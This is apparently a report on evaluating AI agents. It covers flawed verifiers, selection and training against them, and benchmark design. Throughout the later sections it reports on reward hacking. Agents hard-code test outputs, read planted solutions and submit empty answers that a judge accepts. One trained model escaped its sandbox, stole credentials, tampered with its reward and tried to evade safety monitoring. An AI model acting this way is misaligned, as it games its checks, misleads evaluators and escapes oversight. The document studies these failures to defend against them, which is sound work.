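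The model judge had different faults. It scored three identical copies of one output 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175, whereas the programmatic verifier gave all three the same score. On another task, the judge gave only 0.5 to a reference financial memo that should have scored close to 1. The software that prepared documents for the judge had extracted the text and tables but dropped the charts. Even so, the judge marked the chart items as correct while writing that it could not verify them. When the team added a model that could read images, the reference memo's score rose to 0.98. The new set-up also detected that a chart in a leading model's memo showed a loss as a gain, and that memo's score fell to 0.35.

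Scale has a commercial interest in these results, since the post recommends Scale's own method of building verifiers. The 38 failures also concern one kind of error and verifiers from one company's process, so they don't give a general false positive rate. But chance is unlikely to explain the result for that kind of error, because if these verifiers normally caught even one such error in ten, they would miss all 38 less than 2% of the time. The post also reports that the programmatic verifiers agreed with the judge on 99.5% of the items the judge passed, but this figure is less informative because it leaves out the items the judge failed, where lenient checks would show up.

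### Control submissions

Before using a verifier, an evaluator can give it submissions whose correct verdict is already known. Each of the five below tests for a different fault. The examples are for an invoice that the invented agent ought to pay:

| Submission | Invoice example | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer | The agent pays the right amount to the right account | Pass |
| A correct answer by another route | It settles two of the supplier's invoices in one transfer, as company policy allows | Pass |
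| An empty answer | It pays nothing and changes nothing | Fail |
| A copied prompt | It pays nothing and files a report that repeats its instructions | Fail |
| One fatal error | Everything is right except one digit of the account number | Fail |

Even crude controls, such as the empty answer and the copied prompt, can fool a verifier. Shi and colleagues found verifiers that gave over 80% to blank templates or unedited original files, and others that gave high scores to text copied from the prompt. If the verifier includes a model judge, the evaluator should submit each control several times to see whether the verdict changes. The firm should also turn every mistake it finds into a new control, starting with the second payment for invoice 1047.

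Shahidi and colleagues ran similar controls on 142 coding tasks. Their grader is a model that compares each patch with the one the company's engineers had merged. It always passed the merged patch, and it always rejected a patch that added only a comment, a patch from another task and meaningless padding of the right length. But it passed 8% to 28% of patches containing only the first half of the changed files.

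Those controls did not include a correct patch written differently, and the grader turned out to handle such patches poorly. Engineers reviewed 58 of its verdicts and judged 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the grader had rejected a patch for lacking details that the task description never mentioned. Only one engineer rated each verdict, and that engineer could see the grader's reasoning, so the review may have missed some errors.

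Checking that a verifier ranks known models correctly does not replace these controls. Shahidi and colleagues also tried a deliberately bad grader that read only the agent's account of its work, not the code. Its average scores ranked stronger models above weaker ones in all five comparisons, but it passed 90% to 96% of the patches, while the real grader passed 64% to 73%.

### Gates and partial credit

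The 13 verifiers that detected Scale's corrupted numbers needed a different way to add up the points. Suppose the invoice firm gives one point for each of ten requirements. A payment that meets every requirement except that it goes to a fraudster's account scores 90%. A gate prevents this by making one requirement pass-or-fail for the whole task, so a payment with the wrong account number fails even if it meets the other nine requirements.

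Shi and colleagues recommend keeping partial credit alongside the gates, because it shows how close an agent came to completing the task and gives a more useful signal for training. The firm could record the payment to the fraudster as a failure with nine of ten requirements met. A developer would then know that the agent had handled the rest of the task, and nobody would count the payment as a success.

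A pass/fail check that tests the wrong thing can reject good work. In one task from OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark for agents that use computers, the agent has to find an approval letter among decoys and compile a checklist from ten files. The verifier makes a single comparison with a reference file and returns 0 or 1. A leading model scored 0 on this task and two weaker ones scored 1, but we can't tell from the score whether the leading model made a serious mistake or a trivial one. In another task, an agent that schedules a meeting with a small difference in timing or formatting gets the same zero as one that does nothing.

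Gates therefore suit the few errors that would make the work unusable, but only if the verifier can detect them reliably. For the invoice agent, these might be a wrong account, a wrong amount, a second payment for the same goods or a payment for goods that never arrived. The wording of the ledger note should affect only partial credit. The firm should test each gate with the error it is meant to catch and with correct payments made in unusual ways. For example, a rule requiring a separate payment for each invoice would reject the combined transfer, even though it is correct.

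## What happens when agents are trained or selected against a verifier

A verifier's error rates are measured on a labelled sample of runs. They may no longer apply once someone uses its verdicts to choose among an agent's attempts or to train the agent, because both processes favour whatever passes. If the verifier accepts one kind of bad work, that kind becomes more common, even if it was rare in the sample. The agent that wrote a database that stored nothing arrived at its shortcut this way.

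### Retrying until something passes

The simplest kind of selection lets an agent try again until the verifier accepts. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p. A try then produces accepted correct work with probability p(1 − FNR) and accepted wrong work with probability (1 − p)FPR, so among accepted answers:

share that are right = p(1 − FNR) / (p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR)

The number of tries does not appear in the formula. Extra tries make it more likely that at least one will pass, but they don't make a passing try more likely to be right. The table applies the formula to two of the judges Rosset and colleagues tested and to the verifier at the invented invoice firm.

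| Verifier | FPR | FNR | Share right if p = 80% | If p = 10% | If p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 92% | 25% | 3% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | over 99% | 88% | 41% |
| Invoice verifier (invented) | 30% | 5% | 93% | 26% | 3% |

An agent that succeeds 1% of the time needs about 100 tries on average to produce a correct answer, but WebJudge accepts an answer after four or five. Small differences in the false positive rate also change the results substantially. The Universal Verifier's false positive rate was 8% on the runs that outside annotators labelled, and using that rate would lower its 88% figure to about 49%.

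Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that false positives put this ceiling on retrying, however large the budget. They assumed that all models face the same verifier, that it never rejects correct work and that each try is independent of the last. They regard false negatives as a smaller problem because the agent can try again, but each retry after a wrongful rejection also gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. Without false negatives, WebJudge's 25% would be 34%. The formula also assumes that p and the error rates stay constant, but an agent that reads why the verifier rejected its answer might get better at the task or at passing without doing it.

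Stroebl and colleagues tested the idea on short programming problems, with the original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests as ground truth. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often, and some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries. Programs accepted after more tries were also more likely to be wrong, because the easy problems were solved early and the hard ones remained. When a wrong program lost four times as many points as a right one gained, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models in that comparison. Under that scoring, accepting an answer raises the expected score only if the answer has more than an 80% chance of being right. The models are long out of date, but the arithmetic applies to any model on tasks it usually fails.

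### Keeping the version with the best score

Coding agents often work inside a search program that generates many versions of the code, scores each one on a set of tests and builds on the best. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect of this on 30 tasks, from a small file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent sees tests that check each required feature separately, while held-out tests check the same features in combination, without adding requirements. The paper measures the gap between the two pass rates.

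Every model scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, so their scores did not distinguish good programs from bad ones. The gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Weaker models had larger gaps. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

In one search on a C compiler task, the agent first wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search selected a later version that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored outputs. That version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

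But deliberate exploits like this were rare. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but much of it looks like ordinary bad engineering. In one case, the agent wrote a database whose features worked individually but not together, and it passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones. That result misleads a firm that relies on the visible tests as much as a deliberate exploit would, but the difference matters when choosing a fix. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task.

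### What verifier errors do in training

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times, and training pushes it towards the attempts that scored above the group's average. Suppose eight attempts at a hard task all fail, but the verifier wrongly passes one. That attempt scores above average, so training makes the model more likely to repeat it. If instead one attempt succeeds but the verifier rejects it too, all eight get the same score and the model learns nothing from the task.

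By the retry formula, 97% of the attempts that WebJudge rewards would be wrong on tasks with a 1% success rate. Training could still work, because correct attempts would earn the reward 67% of the time and wrong ones 22%, so the correct approach would gain over many attempts. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses this for random errors using Youden's J, which is 1 minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates (0.45 for WebJudge). If J is above zero, the model learns, but more slowly than with an error-free verifier. If J is zero, the model drifts, and if J is below zero, wrong answers take over.

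This reasoning fails when errors follow a pattern. A 22% false positive rate may be an average over many kinds of failure, and a kind that always passes earns more reward than correct work that passes 67% of the time. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that whether a model can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

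The experiments mostly support them. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems while reversing the verdicts on randomly chosen groups of attempts. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the final score stayed within one percentage point of the score from training without errors, though the true loss could be about three points at 20% and more at some lower rates. Reversing 10% of individual attempts seemed to do more damage than reversing 10% of whole groups, but the researchers ran that comparison only a few times.

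Verifier errors that a model can trigger are far more harmful. In a controlled arithmetic experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, the verifier passed any answer containing a particular word. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the error. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model did not adopt it, which is consistent with the idea that a model takes a shortcut only if it earns more reward than solving the problem. In another study, a model trained against an AI judge stopped answering maths questions in 5 of 10 runs and mostly submitted empty replies, which the judge accepted. A flaw can also be harmless. Incomplete tests on one set of programming problems raised the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on held-out tests.

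False negatives do less damage than false positives at the same J, but they still do some. One audit in the review found that 38.5% of the maths answers a rule-based checker had rejected were correct. Models trained with such errors learned more slowly at first and finished at 51.8%, compared with 54.5% when researchers corrected the verdicts. Models also learn to avoid false negatives, and one switched to Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English.

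Measurements of a verifier's accuracy may also go out of date as the model improves. One verifier correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. That comparison did not involve training, but it is a good reason to label new runs during training as well as before it.

### Whether cheating spreads to other behaviour

A model that learns to cheat on one test might learn only that trick, or it might learn to pursue approval in general. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes two models that were trained on examples of exploits and then tested on 13 new types. Both found about 35% of the new exploits when prompted to look for them. Without that prompt, one still used about 25% and the other under 5%. Models with similar ability to cheat can therefore differ in how inclined they are to do it.

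In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to reward hack on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this at AISI with four open models. They told the models about three loopholes, either in the prompt or by first training them on invented documents, and then trained them on coding problems where the loopholes worked.

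Most of the models learned to cheat, but cheating did not consistently spread to other misbehaviour. In the runs that learned from documents, the average rate of misbehaviour was between 5.7% and 12.8%, and one test, about framing a colleague, accounted for most of the increase. One of the comparison models, which were trained in the same way but with the loopholes closed, also began to misbehave more, so part of the increase is hard to attribute to cheating. In two of the four models, training on the documents raised the rate before any reinforcement learning began.

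*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment at Anthropic, in which researchers trained a model the size of the company's Opus models on 80 real training environments they knew were exploitable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to obtain an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack.

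When no grader was in view, however, the model appeared well behaved, and the researchers found no sign of self-preservation or sabotaging research. It seems to have learned to do almost anything for a high score rather than to be generally malicious. An evaluator who tested it only in ordinary conversations would probably have missed the problem.

The experiment shows what can happen when a developer deliberately keeps bad environments, but it doesn't show what normal training does. Another AI model also simulated the results of the agent's actions. When Anthropic later investigated incidents in which its models had broken into real systems, it could not find a single root cause for the models' biased reasoning. Reward hacking in training plausibly contributes to such incidents, but nobody has established how much.

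### Measuring the tendency

A gap between an agent's scores on visible and held-out tests can come from either cheating or incompetence. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes this ambiguity by using tasks that no agent can pass honestly. It changes the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification, for example by expecting 3 where the right answer is 2. The prompt tells the agent to follow the specification and to stop and explain if the tests are wrong, so any agent that passes has broken its instructions.

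GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks adapted from SWE-bench that had one altered result and 54% of those with openly contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems with one altered result. Prompt wording had a much larger effect on contradictory versions of the short problems, where GPT-5 cheated on 92% with loose instructions and 1% with strict ones, than on the SWE-bench tasks, where the rates were 66% and 54%. An evaluator who tests strict instructions on small problems may therefore overestimate how well they work on realistic ones.

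Another approach is to plant a shortcut and record whether the agent takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) introduced the method on text games, and Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied it to 89 programming and system administration tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. They put a folder containing the solution and the tests where the agent could find it, and software recorded every access, so they didn't need a model judge to recognise cheating. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) relied on such a judge in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, an audit of accidental shortcuts in existing benchmarks. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, each of five models attempted every task under five prompts. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent accessed the planted files.

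| Model | No warning | "There may be a loophole" | "There may be a leak" | "Don't open solutions or tests" | "Don't read this folder" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

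(The column headings paraphrase the prompts.)

The first column probably overstates cheating, because the note in the folder only explains what the files are for, although Roth and colleagues describe it as telling agents to stay out. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them. The second column is more informative, because a developer who doesn't know about a loophole can give only a general warning. That warning roughly halved the rate for four models. Gemini's rate rose, possibly by chance, but the warning clearly didn't help. These are also minimum rates, since the software can't detect shortcuts that nobody planted.

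No single test measures a model's general tendency to cheat. Roth and colleagues also ran four of the models on ImpossibleBench, where the models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks. GLM-5.2 cheated least often of the four on ImpossibleBench but most often on the planted shortcuts. On a third test, EvilGenie, none of the four cheated more than 2% of the time. To find out whether its agent will cheat, a firm needs to test it in conditions close to the agent's actual work.

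### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models. Much of the other evidence comes from changing how already-trained models work, and those results may not carry over to training.

Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating on ImpossibleBench to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer genuine tasks. Read-only access to the tests restored their performance and stopped them from editing the tests, but they could still write code that treated the tested inputs as special cases. Held-out tests lose their value if a developer keeps choosing the version that scores best on them, because they then become another target.

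Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments that alternated between a weak verifier and a perfect one during training. Using the perfect verifier on every tenth step made a permanent stall temporary. It had to be used on every second step to prevent a complete collapse, and the model still produced the trigger. Few developers have a perfect verifier, and those who did would have little reason besides cost to use a weak one. In another experiment, retraining the judge on known triggers prevented all eight collapses, but a fresh search found new triggers that still worked 9% to 31% of the time.

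Agents may cheat less if they have an acceptable way to fail. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. They offered this option in the prompt. If training rewards an agent for admitting failure, the size of the reward matters. Suppose the invented invoice firm gives its agent one point for a pass and r points for admitting failure. Its verifier passes 30% of failed payments, so an agent that can tell it has failed scores more on average by admitting it only if r is above 0.3. If some trick passes every time, the agent scores more by using it whenever r is below 1, and at r = 1 it gains nothing by attempting the payment.

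Models can game rewards for honesty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that did this by adding many disclaimers and caveats. The model had also begun writing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that didn't mention one. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

Some methods try to limit what the model learns from any remaining loopholes. In inoculation prompting, the training prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model associates the behaviour with being asked for it. *Steering RL training* cites earlier work in which this reduced reward hacking in a small model that learned from examples. Anthropic also reports that adding training environments designed to teach good behaviour can substantially reduce reward hacking.

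Repairing the environment removes the reward for cheating. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, stronger grading scripts cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs without reducing success on the tasks. Developers have to search for the flaws deliberately. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that agents told to look for shortcuts found them in 22% of 1,860 terminal tasks. This figure measures how many tasks were open to cheating, not how often agents would cheat unprompted. The search also gives developers a list of tasks to repair before training starts.

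Fixing one loophole is seldom enough. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a sudden jump in a model's score on SWE-bench Pro but not on other benchmarks. The company traced the jump to solutions left in the version history of the benchmark's files. After removing them, its staff found more shortcuts, some of which they couldn't close by changing the benchmark alone. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of those in use for loopholes, broken tasks or wrong settings, and put them back only after repairs. Human reviewers had dismissed some of the automated warnings as false alarms, and those flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

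## Choosing tasks that measure what the benchmark claims to measure

Evaluators have to decide what a score should mean before they collect any tasks, because closing every loophole in an environment doesn't help if its tasks test the wrong ability.

### From a claim to a set of tasks

A usable claim specifies an ability, the population of tasks it covers and the decision it will inform. For the hypothetical invoice agent, the claim was that it can pay routine invoices under €5,000 without review. The ability is deciding whether an invoice should be paid and then paying it correctly. The population is every invoice under €5,000 that reaches the mailbox, including blurred scans, reminders and forgeries. Forgeries count even though the claim says "routine", because nobody will remove them before the agent starts work. The decision is whether to let the agent pay these invoices unattended.

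A test built from last year's paid invoices, with the clerk's payments as the answer key, would measure only data entry. The firm has thousands of these invoices, and they are real, but the clerk paid every one, so an agent that pays whatever it receives would score close to 100%.

A developer could also build the test set from invoices that the current agent fails, for example by deleting order numbers and supplier names until it makes mistakes. If nobody could recover the missing details from the firm's records, the test would measure how well an agent guesses what the developer had in mind. Bercovich (2026), in *Good Benchmarks*, describes this as a common way of making bad tasks for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Bercovich recommends comparing what the task's author expected to be hard with what went wrong in the failed runs. If a task is supposed to test fraud detection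 but agents fail because they put a currency sign in a number field, the task needs changing.

The firm would do better to sample from everything that arrived, including what the clerk rejected. But if 1% of invoices are suspicious, a random sample of 200 will contain only about two, so the firm could draw 150 ordinary invoices and 50 suspicious ones instead. Suppose the agent handles 98% of the ordinary invoices correctly and 60% of the suspicious ones. Its score on the whole set is 88.5%, which doesn't reflect the mix of invoices the firm actually receives. Weighting the two groups by how often they occur gives 97.6%, but that figure doesn't show that the agent would mishandle 40 of the 100 suspicious invoices in every 10,000. Since the decision depends heavily on those 40, the firm should report the two rates separately.

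Invented invoices can fill gaps in the sample, but they limit the conclusions the results can support. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) uses synthetic ledgers, orders and bookings, and it states that further evaluation on larger production systems is needed before applying its findings to them.

### The review of 445 benchmarks

Published benchmarks often skip some of these steps. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 articles that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. They were drawn from 46,114 articles at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. GPT-4o mini screened those whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models, and 29 experts made the final selection. The experts recorded how each article defined what it measured, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims. On 46 articles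 that two experts coded separately, chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52, so the percentages are approximate.

Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". About 41% of the benchmarks therefore had a widely accepted definition.

In 12.3% of the benchmarks, all the tasks came from readily available data, and another 27.0% used some. Only 17.1% used any random sampling. Convenient data can bias a test in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, the AIME, an American maths competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME questions doesn't predict how well it will handle larger numbers.

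Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval around a score of 60% runs from about 50% to 70%, so a lead of a few points could easily be due to chance. Only about half of the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

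1. Define the phenomenon.
2. Measure that phenomenon and nothing else.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range.
4. Report the limitations of any reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors that models make.
8. Explain why the tasks and scoring support the claim.

They illustrate the list with GSM8K, a set of school maths problems often used to test reasoning. A model can reason correctly and still get the answer wrong through an arithmetic slip, so they suggest letting the model submit an expression for the scoring software to calculate. The invoice firm could similarly give the agent the correct text of a blurred scan in some runs, to find out whether its mistakes come from reading or from judgement.

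The review covers conference articles up to 2024, so it leaves out many company benchmarks and most recent tests of agents. It describes how researchers designed their benchmarks but doesn't estimate how inaccurate the resulting scores were.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

For agents, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) made such estimates in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They studied 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies used or that had won conference awards, and combined the known faults with their own experience in a checklist. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* has 43 items in three parts:

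- Task validity (10 items) covers the tools and the environment. The environment should reset fully between runs, keep the answers out of the agent's reach and stay the same over time. Someone should verify that every task is solvable, and the benchmark should include a reference solver that completes them all.
- Outcome validity (20 items) depends on the type of verifier. Text matching should accept equivalent wordings but reject a reply that lists every possible answer. State checks should allow for every correct end state and look for unrelated changes. For a model judge, developers should have evidence that it agrees with people.
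- Reporting (13 items) includes publishing the code, estimating the effect of known flaws, and giving confidence intervals. Developers should also report scores for people and for trivial agents, such as one that does nothing.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to SWE-bench, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, GAIA, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven of the ten had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. The table shows the new faults whose effects the team measured.

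| Benchmark | Fault | Size of the distortion |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing passes the requests that an agent ought to refuse | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Text matching accepts a reply containing the whole database | An agent that replies this way scores 40% |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
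| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers in the data but not its shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Matching ignores irrelevant extra text, and a model judge accepts empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after release and broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |

These numbers measure different things. The KernelBench figure is an error in a real result, found by re-examining code that an AI system had written. The SWE-Lancer figure is what an agent could get by cheating. On τ-bench, the agent that did nothing beat one running GPT-4o, which scored 35%. But an agent that looks up the ticket rules and refuses a forbidden refund deserves to pass, so τ-bench overestimates a competent agent by less than 38 points. The database trick probably adds little to this overestimate, since it works on only 2% of the airline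 tasks. OSWorld's 28 points equal the share of tasks that are broken, so an agent could lose at most 28 points to them.

The clearest evidence of repairs comes from an eleventh benchmark, CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws in web applications. It counted one kind of database attack as successful if the command SLEEP appeared in a log, even if the database had not executed it, which inflated scores by 32.5%. Agents could also reach a forbidden server directly instead of making the application do it, and closing that route lowered success rates by 10%. The team fixed both faults while the benchmark was still in development.

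Several of the audited benchmarks now have successors, including OSWorld 2.0 and τ²-bench. A new version may not fix a particular fault, so anyone relying on one of these benchmarks should first test the version they plan to use with an agent that does nothing.

### Tasks that no person has solved

Running an agent that does nothing can reveal tasks that are too easy to pass, but not tasks that are impossible. The most direct way to show that a task is possible is to have people do it. For *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a benchmark of tool use, three experts independently completed each of the 191 tasks. Having people do the task doesn't work if it would take one person years or is beyond anyone's ability.

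One alternative is to plant the solution. The invoice firm could take 10,000 payments and hide among them 12 fake suppliers that share a bank account. The clerk couldn't find them in a night, but the firm would know the answer because it planted them. The agent might also find a real fraud that nobody planted, so someone would have to investigate unexpected findings before marking them wrong.

Planting a solution proves that an answer exists, but not that an agent can find it. If the firm forgot to include the bank details in the agent's files, the task would be impossible. Bercovich therefore recommends a reference solution that works from the same information as the agent and investigates before it answers. A script that only prints the 12 names would not show whether the task was fair.

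*ProgramBench* illustrates the problem. An agent receives a working program and its documentation, and has to write new code that behaves the same way. The original program proves that a solution exists, but every leading model scored 0% when the benchmark came out, according to Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026). *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* describes the task based on seqtk, a tool for biological sequence data. The tests for this task cover two commands that the documentation doesn't mention, and an agent has to pass every test to solve it.

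John Yang, one of the benchmark's creators, said in the Snorkel AI interview that people had also called SWE-bench impossible when it was released. GPT-5.5 solved one ProgramBench task within a week. A score of zero can therefore reflect real difficulty, but that doesn't make the seqtk task fair. Bercovich suggests settling such disputes by adding the missing information and running the task again. If agents solved the seqtk task easily once they were given the names of the two commands, the original task had mainly tested whether they could guess those names.

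For some tasks, a programmatic check or a proof checker such as Lean can confirm an answer that nobody knew in advance. Until an agent finds one, a failure could mean either that the agent isn't good enough or that the task has no solution.

When software can't check the whole answer, people may still be able to judge a specific objection to it. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a maths benchmark built on this principle. Eight models each wrote one question, with an answer, in each of 44 areas of mathematics. The other seven models looked for errors in the answer and ambiguities in the question, and a single confirmed objection removed the question. The other models then attempted the remaining questions, and the model that wrote each question could challenge their answers. Other models judged each objection, and if they weren't unanimous,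 it went to people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science, who could use AI tools. The human judging took about 90 hours in total.

An answer counts as correct if no objection to it succeeds. The resulting model rankings had correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with those from three maths competitions, where 1 means the same order. This is encouraging, but the models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, and almost any maths test would rank GPT-5.2 above GPT-3.5.

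Marro and colleagues also looked for pairs of surviving answers to the same question that couldn't both be right. GPT-5.4, which they used as the judge, found such a conflict in 4.2% of pairs. This count would not include any mistake that all the models shared. The method also depends on errors that a critic can point to. A critic can show that a reconciliation is wrong by identifying one payment, but it is much harder to prove that a set of accounts has missed a fraud.

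### Benchmarks built by AI agents

Some of the best Terminal-Bench tasks took an author and a reviewer well over 40 hours. In contrast, *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) reports that AI agents can find and build a software engineering task in 36 minutes on average, for $0.79. The paper confirms that the tasks run, but cautions that people still need to check other aspects of validity.

Meta's Benchmark Factory uses an AI agent to turn a company's past code changes into benchmark tasks. The agent revises the benchmark until models known to be stronger beat weaker ones by at least five percentage points and all pass rates lie between 10% and 85%. In one case, two models that should have differed scored 70% and 68%, so the agent replaced 81 of the 96 tasks with ones based on larger code changes, and the gap grew to eight points.

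Shahidi and colleagues then tested the finished benchmarks on models and settings not used to build them. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 60.6% at high reasoning effort and 54.4% at low effort. The benchmarks were therefore not merely fitted to the original models.

But this method assumes that the stronger model should win. The researchers rejected one candidate benchmark because a weaker model kept beating a stronger one. The tasks may have been faulty, or the weaker model may have been better at that company's work. A benchmark chosen this way is poorly suited to detecting when an upgrade makes an agent worse at a particular job.

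The check also can't detect a flaw that affects every model. Engineers rated 6 of 30 sampled tasks as poor, 4 of them because the description was unclear or left out necessary details. An omission like that lowers all the scores without changing their order. *AutoSciBench* (2026) checks for this fault with an AI reviewer, which has to decide whether the question and data given to the solver lead to one exact answer and can't use the question-writer's private notes as proof.

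*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a different bias. It uses the scores of a fixed group of agents to make tasks harder, and warns that the tasks may become hard only for those agents. If the invoice firm kept only the invoices that its current agent failed, that agent would score zero by design, and a rival with different weaknesses would look much better.

AI agents are less successful at building cheap substitutes for existing benchmarks. In *EVALBUILDER*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five agents 16 hours each to write about 50 tasks that would rank models in the same order as SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench 2.1. The agents could test their tasks on seven models, and three others were held out. Across all ten models, the substitutes ordered between 41% and 69% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. One substitute ordered 70% of pairs correctly among the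 seven test models, but only 14% of pairs that included a held-out model. Flaws in SWE-bench Verified may explain part of the disagreement, but they can't explain why this substitute did so much worse on the held-out models.

The case for AI help is stronger when a person who knows the subject stays in charge. Bercovich finds AI very good at reviewing tasks, but reports that tasks get worse when authors also use AI to answer the reviews. Terminal-Bench used to assign reviewers at random, and those reviewers tidied up tasks whose basic idea was bad. Bercovich now recommends reviewers who could solve the task themselves and have built a task before.

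### Difficulty, versions and retirement

A benchmark is most informative when the systems being compared pass some tasks and fail others, because it can't distinguish between systems that all score near zero or near 100%. Models now approach the maximum score quickly. Marro and colleagues note that it took about three years for a model to pass 90% on GSM8K, whereas Grok-3 scored 93.3% on the 2025 AIME problems as soon as they were available.

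Errors in the answer key also matter more as scores approach 100%. If 5% of the stored answers are wrong, a perfect agent scores 95%, and one that scores 98% must have matched some of the wrong answers. A saturated benchmark can still help check whether an update has broken something, but it is no longer a good way to choose between leading systems.

Developers can respond by making the tasks harder, but this may change what the benchmark measures. Halving the time limit on the invoice test would lower scores by testing speed, which the firm doesn't need overnight. Adding a new kind of fraud would make the test harder while still testing the ability the benchmark claims to measure.

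The environment needs upkeep as well. OSWorld's broken tasks are a good reason to use saved copies of websites, because the same agent should get the same score next year. But saved copies become outdated. If the firm's suppliers switch to electronic invoices, a fixed set of scans will no longer represent what arrives in the mailbox. The firm should release a new version of the test and run at least one agent on both versions, so it can tell whether a change in the score comes from the agent or from the tasks.

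For the same reason, a published score should include the benchmark's version number. *Veritas* (2026) cites version 1.0.0 of τ²-bench, released in March 2026, and version 2 of SWE-bench Pro, released in September. Scores from before and after either release may not be comparable.

A benchmark should be retired when its scores no longer help with the decision it was built for. This can happen because the best systems all pass, the answers have leaked or the work being tested has changed. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified after finding contamination and faulty tests.

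### When a flawed benchmark still ranks systems correctly

Defenders of imperfect benchmarks can argue that most users only want to know which system is better, and that faults affecting every system equally don't change the ranking. Benchmark Factory supports this argument, since its benchmarks ranked unfamiliar models in the expected order even though a fifth of its sampled tasks were poor.

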